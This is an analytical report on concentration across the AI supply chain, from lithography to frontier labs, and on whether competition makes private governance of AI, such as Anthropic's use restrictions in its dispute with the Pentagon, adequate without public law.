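# Competing AI Labs, Concentrated Supply Chains and the Adequacy of Private Governance

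## The AI supply chain and what adequate private governance would require

A chain of industries produces advanced AI systems. A few companies build the machines that print chips, others make the chips, and others rent out computing, train models and sell products based on them. Governments regulate parts of this chain, but its companies also write many of the rules on how people may use AI, in contracts, usage policies and published safety policies. Whether these private rules can substitute for public ones depends a good deal on how many companies operate at each step.

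Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI service to search the messages and movements of its country's citizens. One company with a suitable model refuses, but several others have models about as good and could agree. The refusal may prevent the surveillance, delay it, or only change the supplier. If no other company could supply the service, the refusal would certainly have an effect, but a few executives would then have decided a question of public policy. The United States has come close to this situation. The Defense Department hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at the same time, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025), and in 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic over two uses that the company would not permit.

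### The layers of the chain

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply the machines, chips, computing, models and applications that go into AI systems. Each of these stages is called a layer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives those inputs is downstream. Raw materials are therefore at the upstream end of the chain, and the final user is at the downstream end.

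Near the start of the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses such machines to fabricate chips. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one part. The memory, a fast kind stacked beside the processor, comes from companies such as SK Hynix. The finished part is an accelerator, a chip suited to the huge number of parallel calculations that AI needs. Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators but fabricates none of them. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services fill data centres with accelerators and rent out the computing power. Labs such as Anthropic use computing power to train models and run them for customers. At the end of the chain, companies build the models into applications. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon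 Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* notes that the data analytics company Palantir had integrated Anthropic's model Claude with its products.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, traces ChatGPT back through the layers of the AI supply chain, from the model GPT-4 to Microsoft's Azure cloud to chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Some companies occupy several of these layers. Aguirre's *On Labs and Fabs* (2024) maps 25 leading companies and places Google's parent Alphabet at the frontier in chip design, cloud and models, while Anthropic appears only at the model layer. A company in Anthropic's position can refuse to supply a model, but it has to buy nearly everything the model runs on.

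A layer of the AI supply chain is multipolar when it has several companies and none can dictate terms to the rest. It is concentrated when one or very few companies hold most of the supply or capability. A chain can be multipolar at one layer and concentrated at the next. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day) is split among a dozen providers, while ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines. People also disagree about how to classify a layer. *An Antimonopoly Approach* calls the cloud layer highly concentrated because three firms dominate it, but the layer falls short of that label on the index Akimitsu uses.

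Upstream concentration matters even to a buyer who can choose among many competing models. Economists measure an input's weight by its share of a product's cost. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 1 per cent of the cost raises the total by about 1 per cent, which a buyer will hardly notice, but losing that input stops production. Akimitsu therefore sees the threat from many concentrated inputs as lost supply rather than high prices. A layer is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers and buyers cannot replace them quickly enough. A refusal to supply at a chokepoint affects every company downstream, whereas at a multipolar layer the buyer can turn to another supplier.

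### Private rules and refusals

Vandenbergh's *Private Environmental Governance* defines private governance as the pursuit of public ends through private standards, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution. It adds that corporations report that supply contracts constrain their use of toxic substances more than the federal toxics statute does. Brookings' *Public Policymaking by Private Organizations* (2016) gives the everyday example of UL, a company that certifies that microwave ovens will not start fires. For AI, the term covers the rules that companies set and enforce themselves through contracts, usage policies, safety frameworks (labs' published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards) or industry bodies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, says that enforcement of industry self-regulation rests on "reputation,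 contract, and bilateral pressure".

Maurer's *The New Self-Governance* (2017), a study of private standards in six industries, gives good reasons to want private rules. Private bodies usually act faster than governments, can act when legislatures deadlock, can reach across borders and know more about what is technically feasible.

A corporate refusal is a company's decision not to build, sell or permit something that a buyer wants and could pay for. The mildest form is refusing to permit, where the company sells the product but forbids certain uses through a term called a use restriction. Such terms are ordinary, and Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives limits by country, by industry and on use by children as examples. Anthropic's refusal was of this kind, since it sold Claude to the military but ruled out mass domestic surveillance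 and autonomous lethal weapons. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls the practice "reverse regulation" because a private firm dictates terms to a public institution.

### The argument that competition makes private rules enough

The optimistic argument has four steps. First, several companies will compete at each layer of the supply chain. Second, this competition will prevent any of them from dictating terms to the others or to the public. Third, customers, staff and rivals will then discipline each company. Fourth, the rules that companies write under that discipline will be adequate, so the state will need to add little.

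The opening premise is currently true of models but not of lithography, and it may not remain true even of models. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) predicts that the commercial AI industry is likely to become less competitive because incumbents control computing, data and distribution.

The idea that competition prevents private power is old. Political theorists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries reasoned that competition makes profit margins so thin that a company that tries to dictate to others goes out of business. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* offers a modern version, describing the dispute as, on its surface, ordinary procurement in which the Pentagon states its needs, each company decides whether to meet them, and the Pentagon picks a supplier. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* likewise answers the claim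 of a national security emergency by pointing out that other AI companies exist.

Maurer gives the best account of how discipline might work. When a few large companies avoid competing on price, they still compete on quality and reputation, including for social responsibility. Shoppers who pay much the same for every brand can switch overnight, so companies obsessed with market share must please them, which makes consumers a "shadow electorate". Canned tuna is the clearest example. After newspapers reported that fishing fleets were killing dolphins, StarKist announced that it would buy only tuna caught under a dolphin-safe standard, and its two main rivals followed almost at once. The three companies had 84 per cent of American sales. Worldwide dolphin deaths from fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. The US government also applied diplomatic pressure and passed a law, though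 Maurer doubts that either mattered much.

This mechanism needs several companies, few enough to sustain a standard but enough to punish one that ignores its customers. Private standards do not survive under perfect competition, because some company will always serve customers who do not care about them. In a monopoly, executives can follow their own ethics or greed as long as the company breaks even.

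Evidence of similar discipline among AI labs is suggestive at best. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts one case. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same first step. It looks as if Anthropic responded to pressure from staff and OpenAI matched its rival, but the sequence alone cannot establish either cause.

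The argument is weakest in its conclusion that private rules suffice. Tuna buyers wanted dolphins protected, so customer pressure supported the rule. A defence ministry that wants surveillance is also a customer, but its pressure works against a rule that forbids surveillance. In most of Maurer's cases, large buyers imposed standards on many small suppliers, and once enough buyers had joined, the remaining buyers no longer bought enough to keep even one non-compliant supplier in business. An AI lab that refuses a government is instead a supplier imposing a rule on a buyer, and one willing competitor can be enough to undo that rule.

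### Too many suppliers, or too few

Critics who stress the number of suppliers argue that a lone refusal achieves nothing, because the buyer switches to a company that agrees (substitution) and the forbidden use goes ahead. OpenAI signed a new contract with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks broke down, and by the end of August 2026 the department's AI portal offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The same reasoning applies to the pace of research. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only itself, so a lab that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. On this view, a layer of the supply chain with several competing companies weakens private governance, and any one lab's scruples matter less as the labs become more evenly matched.

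Other critics fear that refusals will work. If only a few companies can supply a capability that governments and the public need, their unelected executives gain a veto. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military conducts itself, and that Amodei conceded that Anthropic is not a democratically elected body. An essay in Lawfare compares the case to Lockheed Martin selling the Pentagon a fighter jet and then choosing its missions. Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions but argues that a boardroom should not set them, since the public cannot remove its members. This objection applies even if the company is benevolent. Maurer notes that American courts and political philosophers have long treated the mere possibility of abuse by a monopolist as unacceptable.

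These objections cannot both fully apply to the same refusal at the same time, because an executive whose refusal changes nothing has no veto. They can apply one after the other, because replacing a supplier takes time. Hegseth gave his own department six months to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, which suggests that the company had some leverage at first and that the Pentagon expected it to fade. The objections can also apply at different layers of one supply chain, because a lab with close competitors may be easy to replace while the maker of its chips is not.

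### Four tests of adequacy

The adequacy of private governance should be judged by four tests that do not depend on whether one likes the company or its rule. The rule must stop the use it targets, withstand commercial pressure, withstand government pressure, and be accountable to people outside the company.

A lab that refuses to support a use may still fail to prevent it, because the buyer can go to another supplier or accept the restriction and then ignore it. Gantt thinks Anthropic almost certainly cannot monitor what the Pentagon does with Claude in certain classified settings, and doubts that a court would stop a president's military operation over a broken contract. Reports also suggest that many of the Pentagon's AI deals fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, and another Lawfare essay explains that the guardrails in such deals are whatever the parties negotiated. Private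 rules can still do some good even when they don't fully prevent a harm. Private forestry rules push some logging onto uncertified land, but Maurer judges them a significant improvement in most circumstances. Similarly, a lab's refusal achieves something if it delays a harmful use or leaves the buyer with a worse tool.

Companies face commercial pressure to abandon a self-imposed rule when keeping it costs them money, so a rule that has never lost a company a sale is weak evidence of whether private limits withstand that pressure. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) calls restraint a potential competitive disadvantage in a race for market share and predicts that markets will erode private limits. What happened to an earlier pledge gives that prediction some support. Seven leading AI companies promised at the White House in 2023 to test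 powerful models for safety before release, and by 2025 most had quietly retreated, according to Gantt.

Governments can put more pressure on companies than customers can, because governments also regulate, prosecute and blacklist. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label two to one in September 2026, although a judge in California had found a parallel measure illegal (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Governments can also exert pressure without making threats. In 2009, makers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences, with trained biologists checking some of them by hand. According to Maurer, the US government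 then issued weaker, non-binding guidelines that relied on computers alone, and the companies' talks on stricter standards more or less stopped.

Because it is debatable whether a company's rule should survive pressure from an elected government at all, the test is best read as distinguishing law from coercion. A company fails if it gives way to a threat of ruin, but not if it changes its rule because a legislature has openly passed a statute. Amodei has said that Congress should settle the matter, and Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) calls for new limits on military uses and stronger legal protection around procurement.

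Answering to outsiders requires more than publishing a policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance, credits the labs with doing more on safety than any law required, but finds that they fail on legitimacy and accountability because they define the risks, run the tests and interpret the results. Gantt notes that the US government made Anthropic disable its newest models in June 2026, so the paper's claim that no institution can force a lab to withdraw a model no longer holds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that better internal procedure can make company decisions less arbitrary but cannot supply public authorisation. *Beyond Training* finds that pure self-regulation blocks three of the mechanisms it examines, because each needs a trusted third party to vouch for the result.

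Maurer would reply that consumers are outsiders, and that about as many Americans regularly shop at Target as vote in midterm elections. That argument works for tuna but less well for surveillance, where the people being watched are not the ones buying the service. To be answerable to them, a company would need something closer to what Rosenbacke and colleagues call control, in which an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system, and is accountable for failing to act. At most labs today, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They add that banking supervision also started as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute.

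## How many companies there are at each layer

Whether a buyer can buy elsewhere after a company refuses to sell depends first on how many other companies sell the same thing. The number of sellers is a poor guide on its own, because one seller out of ten may still make 90% of the sales. Competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with a huge number of tiny companies scores close to zero.

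If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares, 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which here is 3.3. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, equivalent to about five and a half equal companies. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500, equivalent to four equal companies.

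### From models to lithography

Akimitsu compared the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale in August 2026. The last column of the table shows the figures divided by 10,000.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| *US "highly concentrated" mark* | | *1,800* | *5.6* |
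| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration is much higher upstream than downstream. For some steps Akimitsu had only the leader's share, but that is enough to set a minimum for the index. One company supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, so the index for accelerators is at least 86 squared, or about 7,400. Further upstream, the figures are for countries instead of companies. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an index of 9,804 regardless of how many Chinese companies share that output. Concentration in one country matters because its government can license or stop exports, and China banned gallium exports to the United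 States in 2024.

The lithography score is certain because only ASML makes the machines. The memory and packaging shares come from market analysts, and the cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity. When a source groups small companies together, Akimitsu leaves the squares of their shares out of the sum, so each index is a minimum. This omission hardly matters at the top of the scale. Even if a single rival did all the packaging that TSMC does not, the packaging index would rise only to 8,200. If the analysts had overstated TSMC's share by ten points, the index would still be about 6,400. Errors of that size would not remove the contrast between the two ends of the chain.

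The figure for models is the least reliable. It uses shares on 20 July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and companies that buy directly from a lab. Akimitsu also gives an index based on which organisations released frontier models in 2025, regardless of how much the models were used. That index is around 490, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. Grouping frontier model releases by country gives an index of over 5,500 for the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, though this is based on only 23 models.

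### The suppliers a particular buyer can use

An index's accuracy depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu argues that a market's boundary should go where substitution becomes hard, and defends the upstream scores on that ground, since chipmakers have no substitute for extreme-ultraviolet machines. But the same principle undermines the low score for models, because usage share puts a cheap model that sorts emails in the same market as one that can find flaws in military software, and the cheap one may well have more users.

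A buyer who needs the best model available might find that only three labs qualify. If those three had equal shares, the index for that buyer would be about 3,300. That is nearly three times the usage figure, which is equivalent to almost nine equal suppliers. For some tasks one lab may be clearly ahead, leaving the buyer with no real substitute until a rival catches up.

Nationality also limits which suppliers a buyer will consider. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter and American developers for 33 per cent. The Pentagon will not give intelligence work to a Chinese lab, so most of that activity belongs to suppliers it would never consider. In 2025 its actual options were the four American labs it hired. If those labs are counted as equal in size, the concentration index is 2,500, and without Anthropic it rises to about 3,300. Both markets are highly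 concentrated by the agencies' standard, though three willing suppliers are still plenty for a buyer that needs only one.

A buyer with modest needs has far more choice than these numbers suggest. The Chinese models in the OpenRouter count are open-weight, which means the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Such models tend to trail the best closed ones, but their developers can no longer deny them to anyone who has a copy. If an older model is good enough to sort through citizens' messages, the number of frontier labs has little effect on whether a government can do it.

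### Who owns and who uses the computing power

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so labs' shares of it give some idea of which ones can keep competing. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much five leading labs were using in December 2025. It measured capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. The estimates draw on financial filings, analysis of large data centres and companies' disclosures of electrical power.

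| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If these five labs were the whole market, the central estimates would give an index of about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half labs of equal size. That figure is somewhat too high because it leaves out every smaller lab, but it is more useful than 1,150 for a buyer who wants a model from a lab with the resources to stay at the frontier. No lab was dominant at the end of 2025, and the smallest of the five had about a third of the leader's capacity. The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either could have been first.

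The ranking may have changed since then, because capacity is growing so fast. OpenAI's capacity, measured by electrical power, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

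The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with around 25 per cent of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four split the remaining 46 points evenly, the five would contribute about 1,150 to an index of ownership concentration. This happens to match the score for model usage and is well below the agencies' threshold. The estimates leave out smuggled chips and group a sizeable minority of the world's chips under "Other".

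Ownership of AI chips is not especially concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly use their parents' chips, but have to share them with the parents' advertising, search and cloud businesses.

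The gap between countries is wider than the gap between American labs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling equipment on each roof, and used its type and size to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They ruled out one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They then used the dates when the other buildings began operating to work out which Huawei chips had probably gone into them.

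Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of the Horinger campus in China at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if Horinger were at the top of the range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times bigger. After a broad search, Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

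Comparing two sites can't establish the national gap, because a country could spread its chips over many smaller sites, and Chinese companies can also rent capacity abroad. But chip production also suggests that China has less computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers nevertheless had two-thirds of the usage on OpenRouter, so a large share of users evidently does not require a large share of the world's chips. They also released more frontier models than American developers in 2025, 79 to 68 by the count Akimitsu uses.

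### A map of ties between organisations

Cen and colleagues recorded the ties between organisations, which market shares don't show. They began with 36 model developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for pages that mentioned each one alongside words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". They then used a language model to extract every pair of organisations that the pages described as related, with the type and direction of each relationship. After merging variant names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. When they checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

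The most central organisation depends on the measure:

- Google has the most ties, 1,345, and most often lies on the shortest path between two other organisations.
- OpenAI comes top on PageRank, which gives more weight to ties with organisations that are themselves well connected.
- Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream, 1,817.

These measures don't show who depends on whom, so Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which orders organisations from upstream to downstream by the direction of their ties. TSMC ranks first for supply in general. The US military ranks last for the supply of models, since it receives models and passes almost none on.

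To look for chokepoints, they sorted the network into clusters of organisations that share many neighbours, then counted each organisation's ties to other clusters. Google leads overall with 574. In computing hardware, Nvidia leads with 165, far ahead of AMD with 48. If such an organisation failed, the effects would certainly spread widely. But a count of ties does not measure whether buyers could replace it, so Akimitsu's index is the better tool for finding chokepoints. TSMC is only eighth on the hardware list, and ASML, the only company in the chain with no competitor, is not in the top ten because it sells to just a handful of chipmakers.

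In the map's own figures, the busiest tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of the relationship strength, and hardware is more concentrated than models, which agrees with Akimitsu. But converted to the usual scale, the concentration index is only 540 for hardware and 360 for models. These scores are low because they are based on each company's share of reported relationships, where a minor partnership counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would give higher figures.

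They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their data only partly support this. Inequality between the busiest and least busy organisations has grown since the end of 2023, and so has the share of the top tenth. But the number of equally busy organisations implied by their index has also risen, so concentration has fallen on that measure. Both can happen when many small newcomers arrive, because they lengthen the tail of the distribution and take a little from the leaders.

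Coverage is most complete around the model developers, where the search began. The sources are public and mostly in English, the searches were run from San Francisco, and private deals are missing. About 80 per cent of the ties in a given month rest on a single document each. The map is therefore a better source on agreements between particular companies than on the shape of the whole industry.

### Rivals that own and supply one another

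Those agreements make the leading labs less independent than a count of them suggests. Google, which makes the Gemini models, is the clearest case, since it also works at the cloud and chip layers. Its own chips provide around three quarters of its computing power. It has also invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it for customers. Cen and colleagues found documents linking the two companies in 44 separate months, with investment links in 40 of them and supply links in 34. In 2026, Google held a stake in Anthropic while the Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic's Claude and offering Google's Gemini on its AI portal.

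Amazon has a similar position. In 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and it provides much of Anthropic's computing. It also makes its own AI chips in large numbers and trains its own models, although in 2024 Aguirre placed both below the frontier.

Microsoft and OpenAI are the most persistent pair in the dataset, with a reported investment tie in all 48 months. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and uses its models in many products, while OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and has invested in xAI. In February 2026 it was also preparing to invest in OpenAI, but news reports differed on the amount. One described a plan for up to $100 billion that had never been a commitment, and another described a deal of roughly $20 billion.

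Some of this money travels in a circle. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft. Such arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier's investment may come back to it as revenue. They can also arise simply because the industry is young and the companies with cash are the ones selling chips and computing. Cen and colleagues found their examples by searching the dataset for them, so their paper doesn't show how common such circles are.

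Labs even rent from direct competitors. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic is the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business, according to the newsletter *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). xAI, Anthropic and Google are three of the four labs that the Pentagon hired in 2025.

Large technology companies hold non-controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Siegler (2026) in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. He reads the stakes as hedges in case the investors' own models fall behind, and suspects that the investors avoided control only because it would have raised concerns. Aguirre puts more weight on the labs' need for guaranteed access to computing for large training runs, which a partnership with a cloud company provided without a takeover.

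By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates of computing use, counting Google and Anthropic as one company would raise the index for the five labs from about 2,200 to about 3,200, equivalent to going from four and a half equal-sized labs to three. That is an upper limit on the effect of this one tie, because Google does not write Anthropic's usage policy and the two companies plainly compete. The true figure lies between 2,200 and 3,200, and is closer to the lower number as long as Google leaves Anthropic's decisions alone.

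Having several suppliers also gives a lab some protection. Anthropic can run on capacity from Amazon, Google or SpaceX, and OpenAI can use Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, so losing one cloud would hurt either lab but might not stop it. That protection mostly disappears further upstream. Google's own chips make it much less dependent on Nvidia, but like nearly all current accelerators they need advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of that packaging.

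## Why the number of frontier labs may shrink or grow

At the end of 2025, five American labs had enough computing power to stay at or near the frontier. How many of them last depends mainly on whether training costs rise faster than customers' spending and on how easily a lab that falls behind can copy the leaders.

### How training costs limit the number of labs

A lab pays to train a model once, before selling any use of it, and the training cost is the same however many people use it. Each extra use then costs little. If training costs F, each unit of use costs c and the lab sells q units, its average cost is F/q + c. For example, if training costs $1 billion and a unit of use costs $1, a lab that sells 100 million units spends $11 on each, while a lab that sells a billion spends $2.

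In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from this cost structure that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the market more cheaply than two. But a monopolist's high prices attract rivals. A model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot gives a rough estimate of how many companies can survive.

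Suppose n labs sell identical models. The price falls as total sales Q rise, following P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is the drop in price for each extra unit. Each lab takes its rivals' sales as given and chooses its own sales q to maximise its profit before training costs, (a − bQ − c)q, where c is the cost of supplying one unit. When every lab does this, each sells q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) per unit, and so earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying for training.

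New labs enter as long as those earnings exceed F. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives:

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

If a − c = 80, b = 1 and F = 100, the formula gives 80/10 − 1 = 7 labs. Each sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100, just enough to pay for training. If training costs quadruple to 400, the formula gives 80/20 − 1 = 3 labs, each selling 20 units at a margin of 20. A fourth lab would push the margin down to 16, sell 16 units and earn only 256, so it stays out.

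Market growth makes room for more labs. Quadrupling the number of customers cuts b to a quarter, which cancels a fourfold rise in F, so the market can again support seven labs. In this model, higher training costs reduce the number of labs only when they grow faster than the market.

The number of labs that can survive also depends on how they compete. Two labs with identical models and spare capacity could undercut each other until the price fell to marginal cost, c. Neither could then recover its training costs, and at most one would survive. Competition lowers prices less when labs commit to capacity in advance by signing long contracts for computing power, or when their models suit different tasks.

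### Why a bigger market may not bring more labs

In Cournot's model, technology determines F, as it determines the cost of the smallest workable factory. But labs choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more when a better model would win more customers. The economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). It is sunk because a company cannot recover the money if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition determines the amount. Sutton's main example was advertising by food and drink companies.

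A simple version of the theory has customers who spend a total of S and favour the better product. Raising quality by 1 per cent raises a lab's training bill by γ per cent. With n equally good labs, each earns S/n² before paying for training, so entry continues until F = S/n². Each lab also keeps improving its model until another dollar of training brings in only one more dollar, which happens when 2S(n − 1)²/n³ = γF. Putting the first equation into the second makes S cancel out:

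n + 1/n − 2 = γ/2

The number of labs now depends only on how expensive quality is. If γ is 4.5, the market supports four labs, and each spends a sixteenth of the market's revenue on training. If the market grows tenfold, there are still four labs, but each spends ten times as much on training.

A higher γ allows more labs to compete, because the leaders gain less by outspending everyone else. Seven labs would need a γ of about 10. The value for AI is hard to estimate. Performance improves more slowly as spending rises, which suggests a high γ. But γ depends on what customers will pay for, and it may be lower if a small lead in ability wins a lot of business.

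The industry's short history fits Sutton better than the basic Cournot model. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the three leading developers. Two and a half years later, Epoch AI listed five leading labs, the same three plus Meta's lab and xAI, which both had very rich backers. Most of the industry's growth went into bigger budgets at a few labs, as the steep rise in Anthropic's spending on computing illustrates.

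### One company, or three or four

Vipra and Korinek expected one producer or a small number at the frontier, and intense competition among models behind it. Training costs were only one of their reasons for expecting so few producers. A company that has built one large model can also adapt it to a new use more cheaply than a newcomer can start from nothing. Talent, data and computing power are all scarce, and early leaders can build up a customer base, though only by spending heavily on products and distribution. Vipra and Korinek were responding to a leaked memo from a senior Google engineer, which claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real barrier against competitors. They thought the memo was roughly right about models behind the frontier but wrong about the frontier itself.

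The market has not consolidated into a single producer. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but several labs have since caught up. *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra's 2025 version of the argument in the journal Economic Policy, describes fierce competition among the leading labs and treats greater concentration as a future danger.

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he expects AI to have as many companies as cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" players. He does not expect a monopoly. Monopolies such as Facebook's, he said, usually come from network effects, where each user makes the service more valuable to the others, while high costs of entry lead to industries with a few companies.

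Amodei's reasoning about entry is similar to the arithmetic above. A new company might need $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits it hoped to earn. He cited the Cournot equilibrium to explain why profits would not fall to zero with three companies. He also expects models to differ from one another more than cloud services do, which would further weaken price competition.

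Patel objected that the three leading labs were not making a profit. Amodei answered with made-up round numbers. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. In the same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model and reports a large loss. He thinks profits will appear when training budgets stop multiplying.

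That answer means the present number of labs depends on expected profits. In the Cournot model, labs stay if they can cover F, but today's investors are paying for a much larger F, hoping for future sales. If investors lose confidence, the number of labs could fall quickly without any change in technology. Patel also pointed out that a lab can charge only for its advantage over the next best model, so it may have to keep improving forever to make a profit. Amodei disagreed, but he has an obvious interest in a forecast in which Anthropic survives, makes money and has competitors.

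### Copying ideas and hiring people

A lab that lacks the resources to discover everything itself can learn from others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that a result is possible probably helps other labs reproduce it.

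Copying makes it cheaper to match earlier frontier models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level with the least computation. An earlier estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, put the factor at about 3 a year. Even at a factor of 16, a capability that cost $100 million in computation would cost about $6 million a year later. Some of the fall may come from labs copying other models' outputs as well as their designers' ideas.

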